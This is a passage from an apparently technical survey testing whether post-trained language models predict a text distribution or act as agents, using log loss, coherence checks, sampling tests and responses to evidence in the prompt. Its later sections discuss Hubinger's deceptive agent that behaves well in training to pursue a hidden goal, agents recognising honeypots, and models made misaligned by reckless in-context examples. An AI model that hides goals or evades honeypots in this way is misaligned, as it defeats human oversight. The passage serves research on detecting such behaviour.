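Karan and Du also plotted the base model's log probability for each method's responses. GRPO's responses clustered at the highest values, while those from the power distribution were more spread out. If the fourth power described the GRPO model, the two plots should have matched, so the difference counts against it, even though the comparison doesn't use the GRPO model's own probabilities. The results with many attempts per question also count against it, because power sampling eventually solved as many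 questions as the base model did, while GRPO levelled off. A higher power might describe the GRPO model better. Fitting one would require only both models' log probabilities for a set of responses, not samples from the power distribution.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with Qwen3-4B-Base and a GRPO model they trained directly from it. On MATH-500, sampling from the fourth power got 73.5% right, compared with 71.1% for ordinary sampling and 84.4% for GRPO. On the 2025 AIME competition problems, it got 13.8%, hardly better than the 13.3% from always choosing the most likely token, while GRPO got 22.9%. On the 2024 problems, sampling from the fourth power did worse than always choosing the most likely token.

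The gain on MATH-500 looks small compared with Karan and Du's partly because Zhang and colleagues' ordinary sampling already used a temperature of 0.6. In the table above, sampling from the power distribution beats low-temperature sampling by only 5.8 points. The sampler also handled long solutions poorly. On AIME, the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. It may not have reached the power distribution there, so the poor accuracy is not clear evidence against the distribution itself.

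### Where the trained model prefers a different token

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues is more directly relevant to Q, although they again measured only accuracy. They had the base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but inserted the GRPO model's most probable token wherever it differed from the base model's. This happened at about 4% of positions, and accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the GRPO model. When they kept the same opening word but inserted the base model's most probable token at later disagreements, accuracy reached only 14.7%.

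Much of the gain therefore depends on positions where training changed the ranking of tokens. A temperature cannot change that ranking, even if it is set separately at each position, so the temperature candidate fails for this model at the positions that matter most. Raising the probabilities of whole responses to a power is still a candidate, because it can reverse the order of individual tokens, as it did for the first letter in the two-letter example.

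The same experiment allows a rough check of the filtered base model. The GRPO model consistently opens with "Alright", while the base model opens in many different ways. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright" raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%. Filtering by a checker multiplies an opening's probability by the accuracy after that opening, divided by the overall accuracy. The average accuracies give a factor of only about 1.3, so an opening that the base model uses 5% of the time would rise to less than 7%, far below the GRPO model's rate. A tilt that rewards right answers with 1 and wrong ones with 0 can't raise the probability by more than this factor, however small β is.

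The calculation is rough because the factor varies from problem to problem and the GRPO model learned its habit on other problems. But the gap is large, which suggests that training did more to this model than remove wrong answers. The habit may have spread through the weights that all prompts share, or grown through the self-reinforcement among equally rewarded answers that Sinha and colleagues describe.

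### Predicting the demonstrations

A demonstration corpus has no formula for its distribution, so a researcher tests a trained model's fit by measuring its log loss on new examples. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) ran tests of this kind in *Predicting vs. Acting*, comparing Llama 2 with two RLHF models built on it, Llama 2 Chat and Tülu 2, and OLMo with its RLHF version. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token, so a lower value means better prediction.

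They used nine corpora:

- Wikipedia, web text and scientific papers, as in pretraining data
- news stories and scientific papers that appeared after the models' development
- a set of instructions with responses
- three chat datasets, one from the OpenAssistant project and two from Anthropic, on helpfulness and harmlessness

The RLHF models predicted text consistently worse than the base models they were trained from. This is unsurprising for web pages and encyclopedia articles, but the gap also appeared on the instruction and chat data, which resemble what developers use to train assistants.

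Li and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further on each corpus to see whether the RLHF models would catch up, but they remained worse. RLHF had therefore changed the models in a way that a little further training could not easily undo. The experiment doesn't show whether longer training would close the gap.

They also checked whether the RLHF models still ranked tokens correctly despite their distorted probabilities. The models had to guess the last word of narrative passages, and the score was the number of wrong guesses ranked above the right one. The average rose from 7.6 in the base model to 10.0 after RLHF for Llama 2 7B, and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70B model. Changing the temperature doesn't reorder tokens, so a temperature change alone can't explain Llama 2 Chat's shift, at least on these passages. Zhang and colleagues' result shows that GRPO training reorders tokens in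 a newer model too.

These results are evidence against the view that an RLHF model predicts what demonstrators would write. If it did so optimally, no other model could have a lower log loss on demonstrations, yet the base model has a lower loss on similar text. The evidence is inconclusive because public chat datasets only approximate the demonstrations that a particular developer collected. A stricter test would use the developer's own demonstrations, score only the assistant's replies, and include the model from just after supervised fine-tuning. If that model predicted the demonstrations well and the final one did not, the later preference training would be responsible.

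The same results are not evidence against a reward tilt. In the earlier example, demonstrators answer A, B and C 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, and the base model gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. If a grader rewards only B and β is 0.5, tilting the base model changes its probabilities to 20.6%, 76.0% and 3.4%. A model that matches this tilted distribution perfectly has a log loss of 1.47 on the demonstrators' answers, compared with 0.70 for the base model. A model can therefore show the same pattern as the models that Li and colleagues tested, even when it predicts its own target as well as possible.

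The gap that remained after further training is also compatible with a tilt. Recovering the base model's probabilities from a tilted model requires dividing out the reward factor. To do this, a network would have to learn the reward of every kind of text, and a limited amount of extra training may not be enough.

### Low loss on self-generated text

Li and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they measured each model on text it had written itself, where the RLHF models had lower perplexity than the base models. When an RLHF model continued its own text, its most probable token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. On text written by people, the RLHF models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did.

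A low loss on self-generated text is weak evidence that a model predicts well. When a model samples at a temperature of 1, its expected loss on its own text equals the entropy of that text, so a low value only means that the text varies little. Li and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens, which together made up 90% of the probability, and this tends to lower the loss further. They tried to control for variety by adjusting the cut-off until the two kinds of model produced similar proportions of distinct short phrases, and the base model was still less confident. But responses with equally varied phrases can still differ in how predictable each token is.

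Li and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each of 80 prompts and looked for runs of ten tokens that recurred. In the RLHF models, a prompt's most common run appeared in about 60% of its responses on average. Responses to the same prompt shared long passages in the same order, with more varied text in between. Li and colleagues call the shared passages anchor spans and suggest that they serve as an implicit outline. In their view, a system that pursues a goal over a long text has to make its own future predictable, so it unavoidably loses some accuracy in predicting other people's text.

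The anchor spans could come from planning, but a reward tilt could also produce them if responses containing those spans scored well. A further test used simple linear readouts of the networks' internal activations to predict tokens up to three steps ahead. Readouts from the base model predicted the RLHF model's text better than readouts from the RLHF model predicted the base model's text. This fits a tilt, which reweights text that the base model can already write, but it would also fit most other ways of narrowing the base model's output.

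### Measuring the distance to a tilted target

To measure the distance directly, a researcher can give each response a weight

w(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / M(y).

If M matches the tilt exactly, every response to a prompt has the same weight w, equal to the tilt's normalizing constant Z. In general, the average of ln w is ln Z − KL(M ‖ tilt) over responses drawn from M, and ln Z + KL(tilt ‖ M) over responses drawn from the tilt. Subtracting the first average from the second removes Z and leaves the sum of the two divergences. The responses drawn from the tilt are essential because M's own responses may give no information about text that M has stopped producing.

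Separating the two divergences requires a good estimate of Z. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) estimates Z by bounding it from above and below. The method generates many texts in parallel, periodically dropping the unpromising ones and copying the promising ones. A learned function, called the "twist", estimates how promising an unfinished text is. Averaging the weights gives a lower bound on ln Z, and including one exact sample from the target gives an upper bound. Both bounds approach the true value as the number of parallel texts grows.

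They used this to measure two training methods. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning method common in early RLHF, and here it minimises KL(M ‖ target). DPG (distributional policy gradient) minimises KL(target ‖ M), as does log-loss training on text from the target. The three targets were toxic stories, one-star reviews, and 15-token passages that led into ten given tokens. The table gives the divergences in nats for the whole text.

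| Target | Method | KL(target ‖ M) | KL(M ‖ target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | PPO | 1.32 | 0.98 |
| Toxic stories | DPG | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| One-star reviews | PPO | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| One-star reviews | DPG | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Filling a gap | PPO | 14.07 | 19.37 |
| Filling a gap | DPG | 4.90 | 13.27 |

The KL(target ‖ M) column shows the extra log loss used so far to judge whether M predicts Q. On the toxic stories and the reviews, the models trained with PPO come fairly close. For scale, Zhao and colleagues also describe a stricter toxic target, for which finding exact samples can take hundreds of thousands of draws from the base model. If one draw in 200,000 succeeds, the base model is about 12 nats from that target. On the gap-filling task, PPO's extra loss is nearly one nat per token. Over a whole text, this means that a typical sample from the target gets about a millionth of the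 probability it should have.

Reinforcement learning can therefore bring a model close to a tilted target or leave it far away, depending on the task. The experiments used GPT-2 Medium and a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, with short texts and known rewards. They show how to measure the distance from the target, but their results are weak evidence about what that distance would be for a large chat model.

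The direction of the divergence matters most when the candidate is the filtered base model. As Dymetman points out, KL(M ‖ filtered) is infinite for any model that gives a rejected response a probability above zero, which ordinary language models always do. KL(filtered ‖ M) does not have this problem. He illustrates the danger with five possible responses, of which the checker accepts the first three. The divergences below follow from his numbers.

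| | Probabilities of the five responses (%) | Extra loss on filtered text | KL(M ‖ tilt) at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10 / 22 / 18 / 25 / 25 | 0.69 | 9.31 |
| Trained model, 7% rejected | 18.6 / 40.9 / 33.5 / 2.8 / 4.2 | 0.07 | 1.15 |
| Trained model, 2% rejected | 5 / 5 / 88 / 1 / 1 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The model that gives rejected responses 2% of its probability puts 88% on a single accepted response, and it predicts filtered text worse than the base model does. But training on the penalised reward minimises KL(M ‖ tilt), and this model is closer to the target by that measure than the model that kept the base model's proportions. A researcher who reported only that divergence would pick the worse predictor.

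A fixed tilt may also be the wrong kind of target when developers train without a penalty. Huang, Yan and colleagues classify training methods by whether the target depends on the model being trained. It doesn't in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the target at each step is the current model restricted to passing responses. The target therefore changes as the model changes, and random errors in one step carry over into the next.

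To study this kind of drift, they gave every response the same reward of −1. With equal rewards, the tilt is the starting model, whatever β is. Their theory predicts that entropy still falls on average, through rare but sharp drops, and they report such drops in their runs. A researcher with saved copies of a model from different points in a real training run could look for the same drift. Differences in reward should explain the changes in odds at every point if a tilt describes the run, whereas the odds between equally rewarded responses will keep moving if drift dominates.

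## Checking whether answers to different prompts fit one distribution

In a coherence check, the researcher asks the model several questions about the same event and tests whether any single distribution over events could produce all the answers. This is one way to apply the requirement that a single Q hold across prompts. Unlike the tests in the previous section, it doesn't require a candidate for Q to compare the model with.

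### Why every language model is coherent about strings

Softmax makes the next-token probabilities add up to 1 at every position. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, and after "yes" gives a full stop 0.9 and a comma 0.1. The two longer strings then have probabilities of 0.54 and 0.06, which add up to 0.6. The same holds at every length, so the chain rule turns any next-token probabilities, even an untrained network's, into a valid distribution over strings. (A model that almost never ended its text could leave some probability on endless strings, but this hardly matters in practice.) Prompts are strings too, so the probabilities a model gives to answers to different prompts are all conditional probabilities of one joint distribution.

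The laws of probability don't relate a model's probability of answering "yes" to "Will it rain tomorrow?" to its probability of answering "yes" to "Will it stay dry tomorrow?", because the prompts are different strings. The two probabilities can be incoherent only if we read them as the probabilities of rain and of no rain. A model that fails this check therefore isn't predicting a distribution Q over events, but it could still be predicting one over text.

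### 0.7 for an event and 0.5 for its negation

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 when asked whether an event will happen and 0.5 when asked whether it will not. In any distribution over events, the two probabilities add up to 1, but these add up to 1.2. Someone who took them as fair prices would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the event happens and 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't, and would lose 20 cents either way. Log loss also penalises the inconsistency. Over both questions, the total loss is 1.05 if the event happens and 1.90 if it doesn't. Answers of 0.6 and 0.4 would reduce these losses to 1.02 and 1.83.

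The same two numbers can be a perfect forecast of text. If 70% of writers say yes to one question and 50% say yes to the other, answering 70% and 50% minimizes expected log loss on what people write. *Are language models rational?* (2024) similarly argues that a model that properly captures incoherent training text should end up with incoherent beliefs.

A reward tilt can produce nearly the same failure from a coherent base model. Suppose the base model gives the event probability 0.6 and its negation 0.4, and the reward model scores "yes" above "no" by 0.41β on both questions. The tilt multiplies the odds of "yes" by 1.5, so the probabilities of "yes" become 0.69 and 0.50. Because these sum to more than 1, the tuned model fits no distribution over events, yet it matches an admissible Q exactly.

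Sharpening cannot make a model that passes the negation check fail it. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.4, raising both to the fifth power and rescaling gives 0.88 and 0.12, which still add up to 1. So if a base model passes the check and its post-trained version fails, post-training did something other than raise the probabilities of yes and no to a power and rescale them.

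### The checks

| Check | What the researcher asks | What coherence requires |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | whether an event will happen, and whether it will not | the two probabilities add up to 1 |
| Paraphrase | the same question in several wordings | the answers agree |
| Parts and whole | the probability of each of several cases, exactly one of which is true | the probabilities add up to 1 |
| Order | a prediction from the same data in several orders | the predictions agree, if order carries no information |
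| Later forecasts | a forecast now, and another after new evidence | the expected later forecast equals the present one |

Each question should go in a separate conversation, since a model that can see its earlier answer can subtract it from 1. The researcher should also repeat identical questions, because random variation alone will make the sums differ from 1. For the order check, the data must be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering is equally probable, as with repeated flips of one coin. Shuffling the sentences of a story is not a fair test because some orderings are more probable than others.

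Passing every check does not show that a model is a predictor. An agent that wants to sell umbrellas might privately put the chance of rain at 0.6 but tell customers 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for no rain. Its answers would be coherent as long as it told the same lie throughout. Failing is also ambiguous, since base models fail some of the checks too. Evidence about post-training has to come from a difference between a base model and its post-trained version.

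### Negation and total probability in the models of 2026

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven post-trained models on a more demanding version of the parts-and-whole check. In one item, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how often each source has been right before. Separate prompts ask for the chance that the plant will close, the chance that one of the sources is careful rather than careless, and the chance of closure in each case. The correct answers fit together as

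0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307,

where 0.258 is the chance that the source is careful and 0.307 is the overall chance of closure. The test compares a model's direct answer with the total that its other answers imply.

For GPT-6.1 Sol the two differed by 1.5 percentage points on average, and for Claude Opus 5.5 by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worst, with an average gap of 0.37 in log-odds, or about nine percentage points when the probability is near 50%. All the models had almost no trouble with simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of the cases add up to 1.

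Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate persistent inconsistency from noise that varies with the wording. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both had an average gap of 0.26. Most of GLM's gap was noise, and the persistent part was too small to distinguish from zero. Gemini's gap included a clear inconsistency that averaging over wordings would not remove.

These models wrote their probabilities out as text after some reasoning. The results show that extensive post-training can leave stated forecasts nearly coherent, but without base models for comparison, they don't show whether post-training helped or hurt. On items like the textile plant, where the prompt supplied every number, all seven models were almost exactly right, which may reflect skill at arithmetic more than a stable set of beliefs. When the event depended on several linked claims all being true, the average gap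 in log-odds was still 0.38 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.23 for Grok 4.7, even though the prompt supplied every number.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) also ran the negation check on token probabilities. They took 160 items, each with three possible labels, and asked separately whether each label applied and whether it did not. They compared Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, with the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B. For Qwen, they used both the probability of "yes" as the first token and the probability the model stated in its written answer.

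| Source of the probability | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average of the sum minus 1 | Pairs with "no" favoured twice | Pairs with "yes" favoured twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | +0.054 | 1 of 480 | 31 of 480 |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | −0.264 | 196 of 480 | 4 of 480 |
| Qwen, written out | 0.122 | +0.054 | 10 of 480 | 47 of 480 |

Qwen's first-token probabilities usually added up to less than 1, and its written probabilities to slightly more than 1. When the label was "entailment" (one sentence follows from another), the average first-token probability was 0.11 for the statement that the label applied and 0.42 for the statement that it did not, a total of 0.53. Although both kinds of probability came from the same weights, a researcher who used only one to judge the other would get the direction of the error wrong.

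Sharpening a coherent model could not have produced that result. But Li, He and Li did not test the base version of Qwen3.8-27B, so the incoherence may have been there before post-training. Jev came closest to coherence on average, and its developer says it was trained by reinforcement learning to make calibrated decisions. If that is true, reinforcement learning does not have to make probabilities incoherent. Jev's separate probabilities for the three labels still added up to 1.14 on average, when they should add up to 1.

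Li, He and Li also point out that their checks are easy to pass. A system would pass them all if it ignored the question and gave every label a probability of one third and every negated label two thirds.

### Paraphrases in Llama 2 base and chat

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the base model Llama 2 7B with its post-trained chat version on 1,000 questions from each of two trivia datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For each question they drew 12 answers, divided equally among different wordings of the question. They converted the answers into vectors and measured what share of the variation came from differences between wordings rather than differences among answers to the same wording.

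| Wordings × answers to each | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat | Expected if wording had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 | 34.0% | 38.0% | 25.5% | 32.1% | 16.7% |
| 3 × 4 | 38.0% | 40.7% | 32.0% | 36.5% | 25.0% |
| 4 × 3 | 44.2% | 46.3% | 40.3% | 43.9% | 33.3% |
| 6 × 2 | 52.8% | 53.5% | 53.4% | 54.6% | 50.0% |

The chat model had a higher share than the base model in all eight comparisons, and Cox and colleagues conclude that it is more sensitive to wording. The base model also exceeded the expected share every time, so it fails the paraphrase check too.

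The formula for the share may exaggerate the difference. It includes a small constant to avoid dividing zero by zero, and when all 12 answers are identical, this constant makes the share 50%. A model that always gave the same answer, whatever the wording, would therefore score 50%, far above the expected value in the first row. If the chat model repeats itself more often, as post-trained models tend to, this alone would raise its average. The gap is also smallest in the last row, where the expected value is already 50%.

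A separate result supports the conclusion without that formula. Cox and colleagues measured how well the spread of a model's answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Replacing 12 answers to one wording with two answers to each of six wordings raised the chat model's score from 79.2 to 83.6 on TriviaQA and from 68.1 to 73.1 on Natural Questions. The base model gained less than one point on either. Varying the wording therefore revealed uncertainty in the chat model that repeated sampling of one wording did not show. The result comes from only one pair of small models from 2023, sampled at a temperature of 0.6.

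### Expected future forecasts

A forecaster who expects to say 0.7 tomorrow should say 0.7 today. Suppose the present forecast is 0.6, and two equally likely pieces of evidence would move it to 0.8 or 0.4. The average is 0.6, which matches the present forecast. If the evidence would instead move it to 0.9 or 0.5, the average is 0.7, and the present forecast is too low given the forecaster's own expectations. Statisticians call a sequence of forecasts a *martingale* if its expected next value always equals its present value.

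For a fixed event about strings, such as whether the finished text will contain "Paris", a language model's probabilities form a martingale automatically, by the chain rule. This property can fail when the forecast is about the next item in a series. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) defines it for a model that answers one question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the context. Suppose such a model gives heads 0.7 on the first flip and 0.6 on the second, whatever the first result was. Its expected forecast has dropped from 0.7 to 0.6, while a martingale's would have stayed at 0.7. The order check fails too, because heads then tails has probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, while tails then heads has probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The model still has a valid distribution over sequences, but not one that suits repeated flips of a single coin.

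Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the property on exchangeable data in the model's prompt. They report violations in three experiments and conclude that language models do not learn from such data by Bayesian inference. This conclusion is reasonable for models used to analyse data. The results are much weaker evidence about whether a model predicts text, because order usually matters in text, and a good forecast of a list that someone typed need not treat its items as exchangeable.

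Researchers also apply the test to beliefs that a model reports before and after reasoning. The method from *Martingale Score* (2025) fits a straight line,

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × earlier belief,

where a slope β₁ of zero means that the earlier belief does not predict the direction of the change. A positive slope indicates entrenchment. If beliefs that start at 0.6 move to 0.8 on average, and beliefs that start at 0.4 move to 0.2, the slope is 2. A negative slope suggests over-reaction, in which beliefs swing back towards the middle.

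*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses the same regression on AI agents and warns that noise in the measured beliefs biases it. If noise makes an earlier belief measure too high, the belief will seem to fall at the next measurement. With a standard deviation of 0.2 for true beliefs and 0.1 for the measurement noise, even a perfectly Bayesian agent will show a slope of about −0.2.

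People who write arguments tend to finish more convinced of what they believed at the start, so a base model that predicted their writing well would also show a positive slope. Entrenchment alone therefore doesn't show that a system is defending its answer, and this test also needs a base model for comparison.

### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

A model can describe a distribution correctly and still not sample from it. To find the cause, a researcher can prompt the model to write out the probabilities, read its token probabilities, and draw samples. If the written probabilities are wrong, the model may lack information about the distribution. If they are right but the token probabilities are wrong, the model has the information but does not use it when assigning token probabilities. If both are right and only the samples are off, the sampling settings are the cause.

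Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls. When asked to describe the distribution instead, it gave 0.70 and 0.30, but it only had to copy those numbers from the prompt.

Their survey experiment is a better test of knowledge because the prompt did not contain the answer. For 100 questions from American opinion polls, they measured the total variation distance between GPT-4o's answers and the real results, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability and runs from 0 to 1. The distance was 0.46 when GPT-4o answered once for each of 100 invented respondents, and 0.22 when it described the whole population's answers in one call. So the model had more information about public opinion than its sampled answers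 showed, though a distance of 0.22 still reflects a sizeable gap in that information.

A smaller model failed in both ways. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to flip a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, and it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. For five common families of distribution, it could name the family and its parameters at least 90% of the time, but the probabilities it wrote out for each outcome were as wrong as its samples.

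*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) reports a similar gap between recognising and producing in a much larger model. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was good at judging which bias had produced a list of coin flips, but did not reproduce the bias in its own flips.

Only comparisons with base models link these failures to post-training. Jang and colleagues made three, using five distributions stated in the prompt.

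| Model family | Average distance, base | Average distance, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

In OLMo-2, whose developers released a version from each stage of training, the distance grew from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after direct preference optimisation and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. But further training on text and code, without instructions, slightly reduced the distance in a Qwen2.5 model, from 0.203 to 0.168.

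This is the strongest evidence in this group that post-training itself changes how a model samples, but there are exceptions. Every base model sampled poorly from the two more complicated five-way distributions, and Llama's post-trained version sampled a 70/30 split better than its base model did (a distance of 0.02, compared with 0.15).

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked base Llama 3.1 and four post-trained versions of it for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The post-trained models strongly favoured 7, which was also the most common answer from base Llama 3.1. But by a standard statistical measure, the post-trained models' answers were roughly ten times as far from uniform as the base answers, and adjusting the temperature did not remove the problem.

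The models also wrote lists of ten random numbers. A random list of this kind contains about three repeats on average, and only one in 650 has none. The base models most often produced three repeats, and the post-trained models most often produced none. Avoiding repeats spreads the numbers more evenly, so the numbers from some of the larger post-trained models looked closer to uniform overall than the base model's, even though their lists were less random.

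People who try to pick random numbers also favour 7 and avoid repeats, so a good predictor of what people write should deviate from the uniform distribution in the same direction as these models. The results show that post-training moved the models further from the distribution requested in the prompt. They don't rule out a Q such as the distribution of numbers a typical person would pick, exaggerated by training.

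A predictable model can also be a poor policy. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that saw the probability of each move and countered the most likely one. A player who chose uniformly at random would break even. Per hundred games, the 70B base model lost 15 more than it won, and Llama's own post-trained version lost 50 more than it won. A policy trained to win this game would have learned to play randomly, so the post-trained model was both a worse policy and a worse sampler here than the base model.

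Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to sample, if the reward asks for it. Arabi and colleagues drew 64 answers to each prompt and gave each answer a reward of

2 × (target probability of the answer − its frequency among the other 63).

If the target is 70% A and 30% B, and the other answers are 90% A and 10% B, another A gets a reward of −0.4 and another B gets +0.4. Apart from a small bias, training stops favouring either answer only when the model's frequencies match the target. For 27 of the training distributions, the starting model's probabilities could be calculated exactly, and the model's median distance from the target fell from 0.37 to 0.09. On five families of distribution not used in training, the method removed 36% of the error beyond what a perfect sampler would show by chance. Selection by reward had brought the model's token probabilities closer to a distribution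 that someone else had written down in advance.

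## Testing whether a model responds to evidence about who is writing

A good predictor of text has to estimate what kind of person is writing, because different people continue the same text differently. New evidence about the writer should therefore change the predictor's output. A system with its own aim has less reason to change its output, since facts about other writers usually matter little to that aim.

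Suppose a model reads a list of arithmetic answers. Of the people who write such lists, 90% are careful and get 5% of their answers wrong, and 10% are careless and get 60% wrong. A good predictor gives the first answer a 10.5% chance of being wrong. One mistake raises the probability that the writer is careless from 10% to 57%, and the chance that the next answer is wrong to 36%. After three mistakes in a row, the chance that the next answer is wrong is 60%. An agent that tries to answer correctly but slips 10.5% of the time would keep the same error rate, whatever mistakes came before.

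### Sensitivity and aggregation

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described two differences of this kind using a pair of imaginary models that might write identical text. One is an agent that behaves well during training so that it can pursue a hidden goal later. The other only predicts what such an agent would do.

A deceptive agent and a model that predicts what such an agent would write differ in *sensitivity to distributional information*, meaning facts about what a kind of system usually does. Suppose both receive convincing proof that most deceptive agents trained in this way end up wanting X. The proof changes little for the agent, which already has its goal, but the predictor should start writing like an agent that wants X.

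Nobody can directly measure whether a model wants X, so Hubinger suggests a milder version of the test. A researcher gives a helpful model good evidence about what most helpful AI systems do. This evidence should change the output of a predictor of helpful systems more than that of an agent that tries to help. The agent's output should still change somewhat, because what other helpful systems do is evidence about what helps. The test can therefore rank models as more or less like predictors, but it can't classify a single model. Evidence about a habit with no bearing on helpfulness would separate predictors from agents more clearly. If most helpful assistants numbered their lists with Roman numerals, for example, a predictor should do so more often, while an agent would gain little by copying them. The model also has to treat the evidence as true, or it will look like an agent even if it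 is a predictor.

The other difference is *aggregation*. A predictor's output combines everyone who might be writing, whereas an agent is only one of them. Hubinger's example is a honeypot, a staged chance to misbehave while apparently unobserved. Suppose 99% of deceptive agents would recognize the honeypot and 1% would not. A researcher who tests one agent will most likely see no misbehavior, however often they repeat the test. A predictor of the whole population should misbehave in about 1% of samples, so 300 samples give a 95% chance of seeing misbehavior at least once.

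An agent that took the bait at random 1% of the time would produce the same count, but the rest of the conversation could distinguish it from a predictor. Once the text shows that its writer took the bait, a predictor should keep writing as one of that gullible minority, while the random agent would still have a 1% chance of taking the bait the next time.

Sharpening can hide aggregation. Raising probabilities to the fifth power, for example, turns 1% into about one in ten billion. A model sharpened this much would look like a single agent in any feasible number of samples, while still predicting an admissible Q.

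### Prompts full of bad behaviour

Hubinger credits Jacob Pfau and Ethan Perez with an easy test in which the prompt contains many examples of the model itself behaving badly. A predictor should infer that a badly behaved system is writing and continue in the same way, whereas an agent that aims to behave well should do so regardless of its past behavior.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a similar experiment on long tasks, which varied the share of a model's earlier answers that were wrong and measured accuracy at the hundredth turn. Accuracy fell as that share rose, even for large models, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering stayed accurate when every earlier answer was wrong. By Pfau and Perez's criterion, reasoning made these models more like agents. A simpler explanation is that reasoning lets a model work out each answer afresh, so the earlier ones matter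 less.

Reasoning does not always help. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that failed attempts in the prompt led reasoning models to make further errors, although frontier models were less affected. In the Game of 24, where players combine numbers to make 24, the new solutions had a similar structure to the failed ones. More generally, models tended to repeat similar errors even when the prompt labelled the earlier attempt as wrong. This looks more like copying than inference about a writer, since a bad player would make many kinds of mistake. In ordinary text, an attempt marked wrong is also usually followed by a different one, so a good predictor would expect a different attempt.

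*Pigeonholing* (2026) compares models' accuracy on each problem with and without earlier mistakes in the conversation, using 50 attempts per problem. For Gemma 2 9B Instruct, the rank correlation between the two accuracies was 0.30 after two mistakes by the assistant and about zero after ten. After ten mistakes, the model was no more likely to solve the problems it had reliably solved without them than to solve the others. The correlation shows that the mistakes changed which problems the model solved, but it doesn't measure how many it solved.

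Incorrect working can mislead a model no matter who wrote it. Harmful advice allows a cleaner test, because a researcher can keep the wording the same and change only its apparent source. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models eight reckless answers about money or extreme sports, then asked 64 questions, mostly on other subjects. The reckless answers appeared either as sample responses, followed by an open slot for the next one, or as excerpts from documents. With the sample responses, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave misaligned answers 30.0 percentage points more often for finance and 31.6 points more often for sports. With the documents, it gave them less than 1% of the time. A predictor should show this pattern, because reckless advice is much stronger evidence about the person who gives it than about someone who consults it.

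Other conditions weaken that reading. When the finance answers appeared as a log of the assistant's earlier responses, only 3.9% of Gemini's new answers were misaligned. Adding a request to continue in the same style raised this to 52.3%. The same request raised the rate for documents from zero to 68.0%, even though they were presented as someone else's work. The log of the model's apparent answers therefore had little effect without the request, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following could explain the results. Grok 4.1's answers depended more on the source. When asked to continue, it gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time after finance advice in its own earlier turns, but less than 2% of the time when the advice came from a software tool.

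GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between sample responses and documents. Pfau and Perez's test would count them as agents, but a predictor could also ignore a bad record if the most likely explanation was that a user had invented it. Without base models for comparison, we can't tell from these results what post-training changed.

### Predicting one person before and after post-training

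Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions in *Spectrum Tuning*. They gave Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B a task description and a series of examples from one source, often one person's answers to a survey. The models had to predict the next example. Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On eight tests of general ability, also with examples in the prompt, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The post-trained models could still use examples, but they had more trouble when the examples carried information about a particular person or source.

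Log loss worsened more than accuracy did. On individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, Gemma's accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4%, while its loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. Overconfidence probably explains much of that rise. The drops in accuracy are better evidence of a weaker response to the person, because a change in temperature could not cause them.

Even so, Sorensen and colleagues averaged their results over different numbers of examples. A post-trained model might start with a worse guess about the person and then learn from each example just as well as the base model. Comparing how much the two models improve from the first example to the last would show whether it does. The task also measures skill at predicting someone else. An agent could have that skill too, so the task doesn't show whether the assistant's own replies come from prediction.

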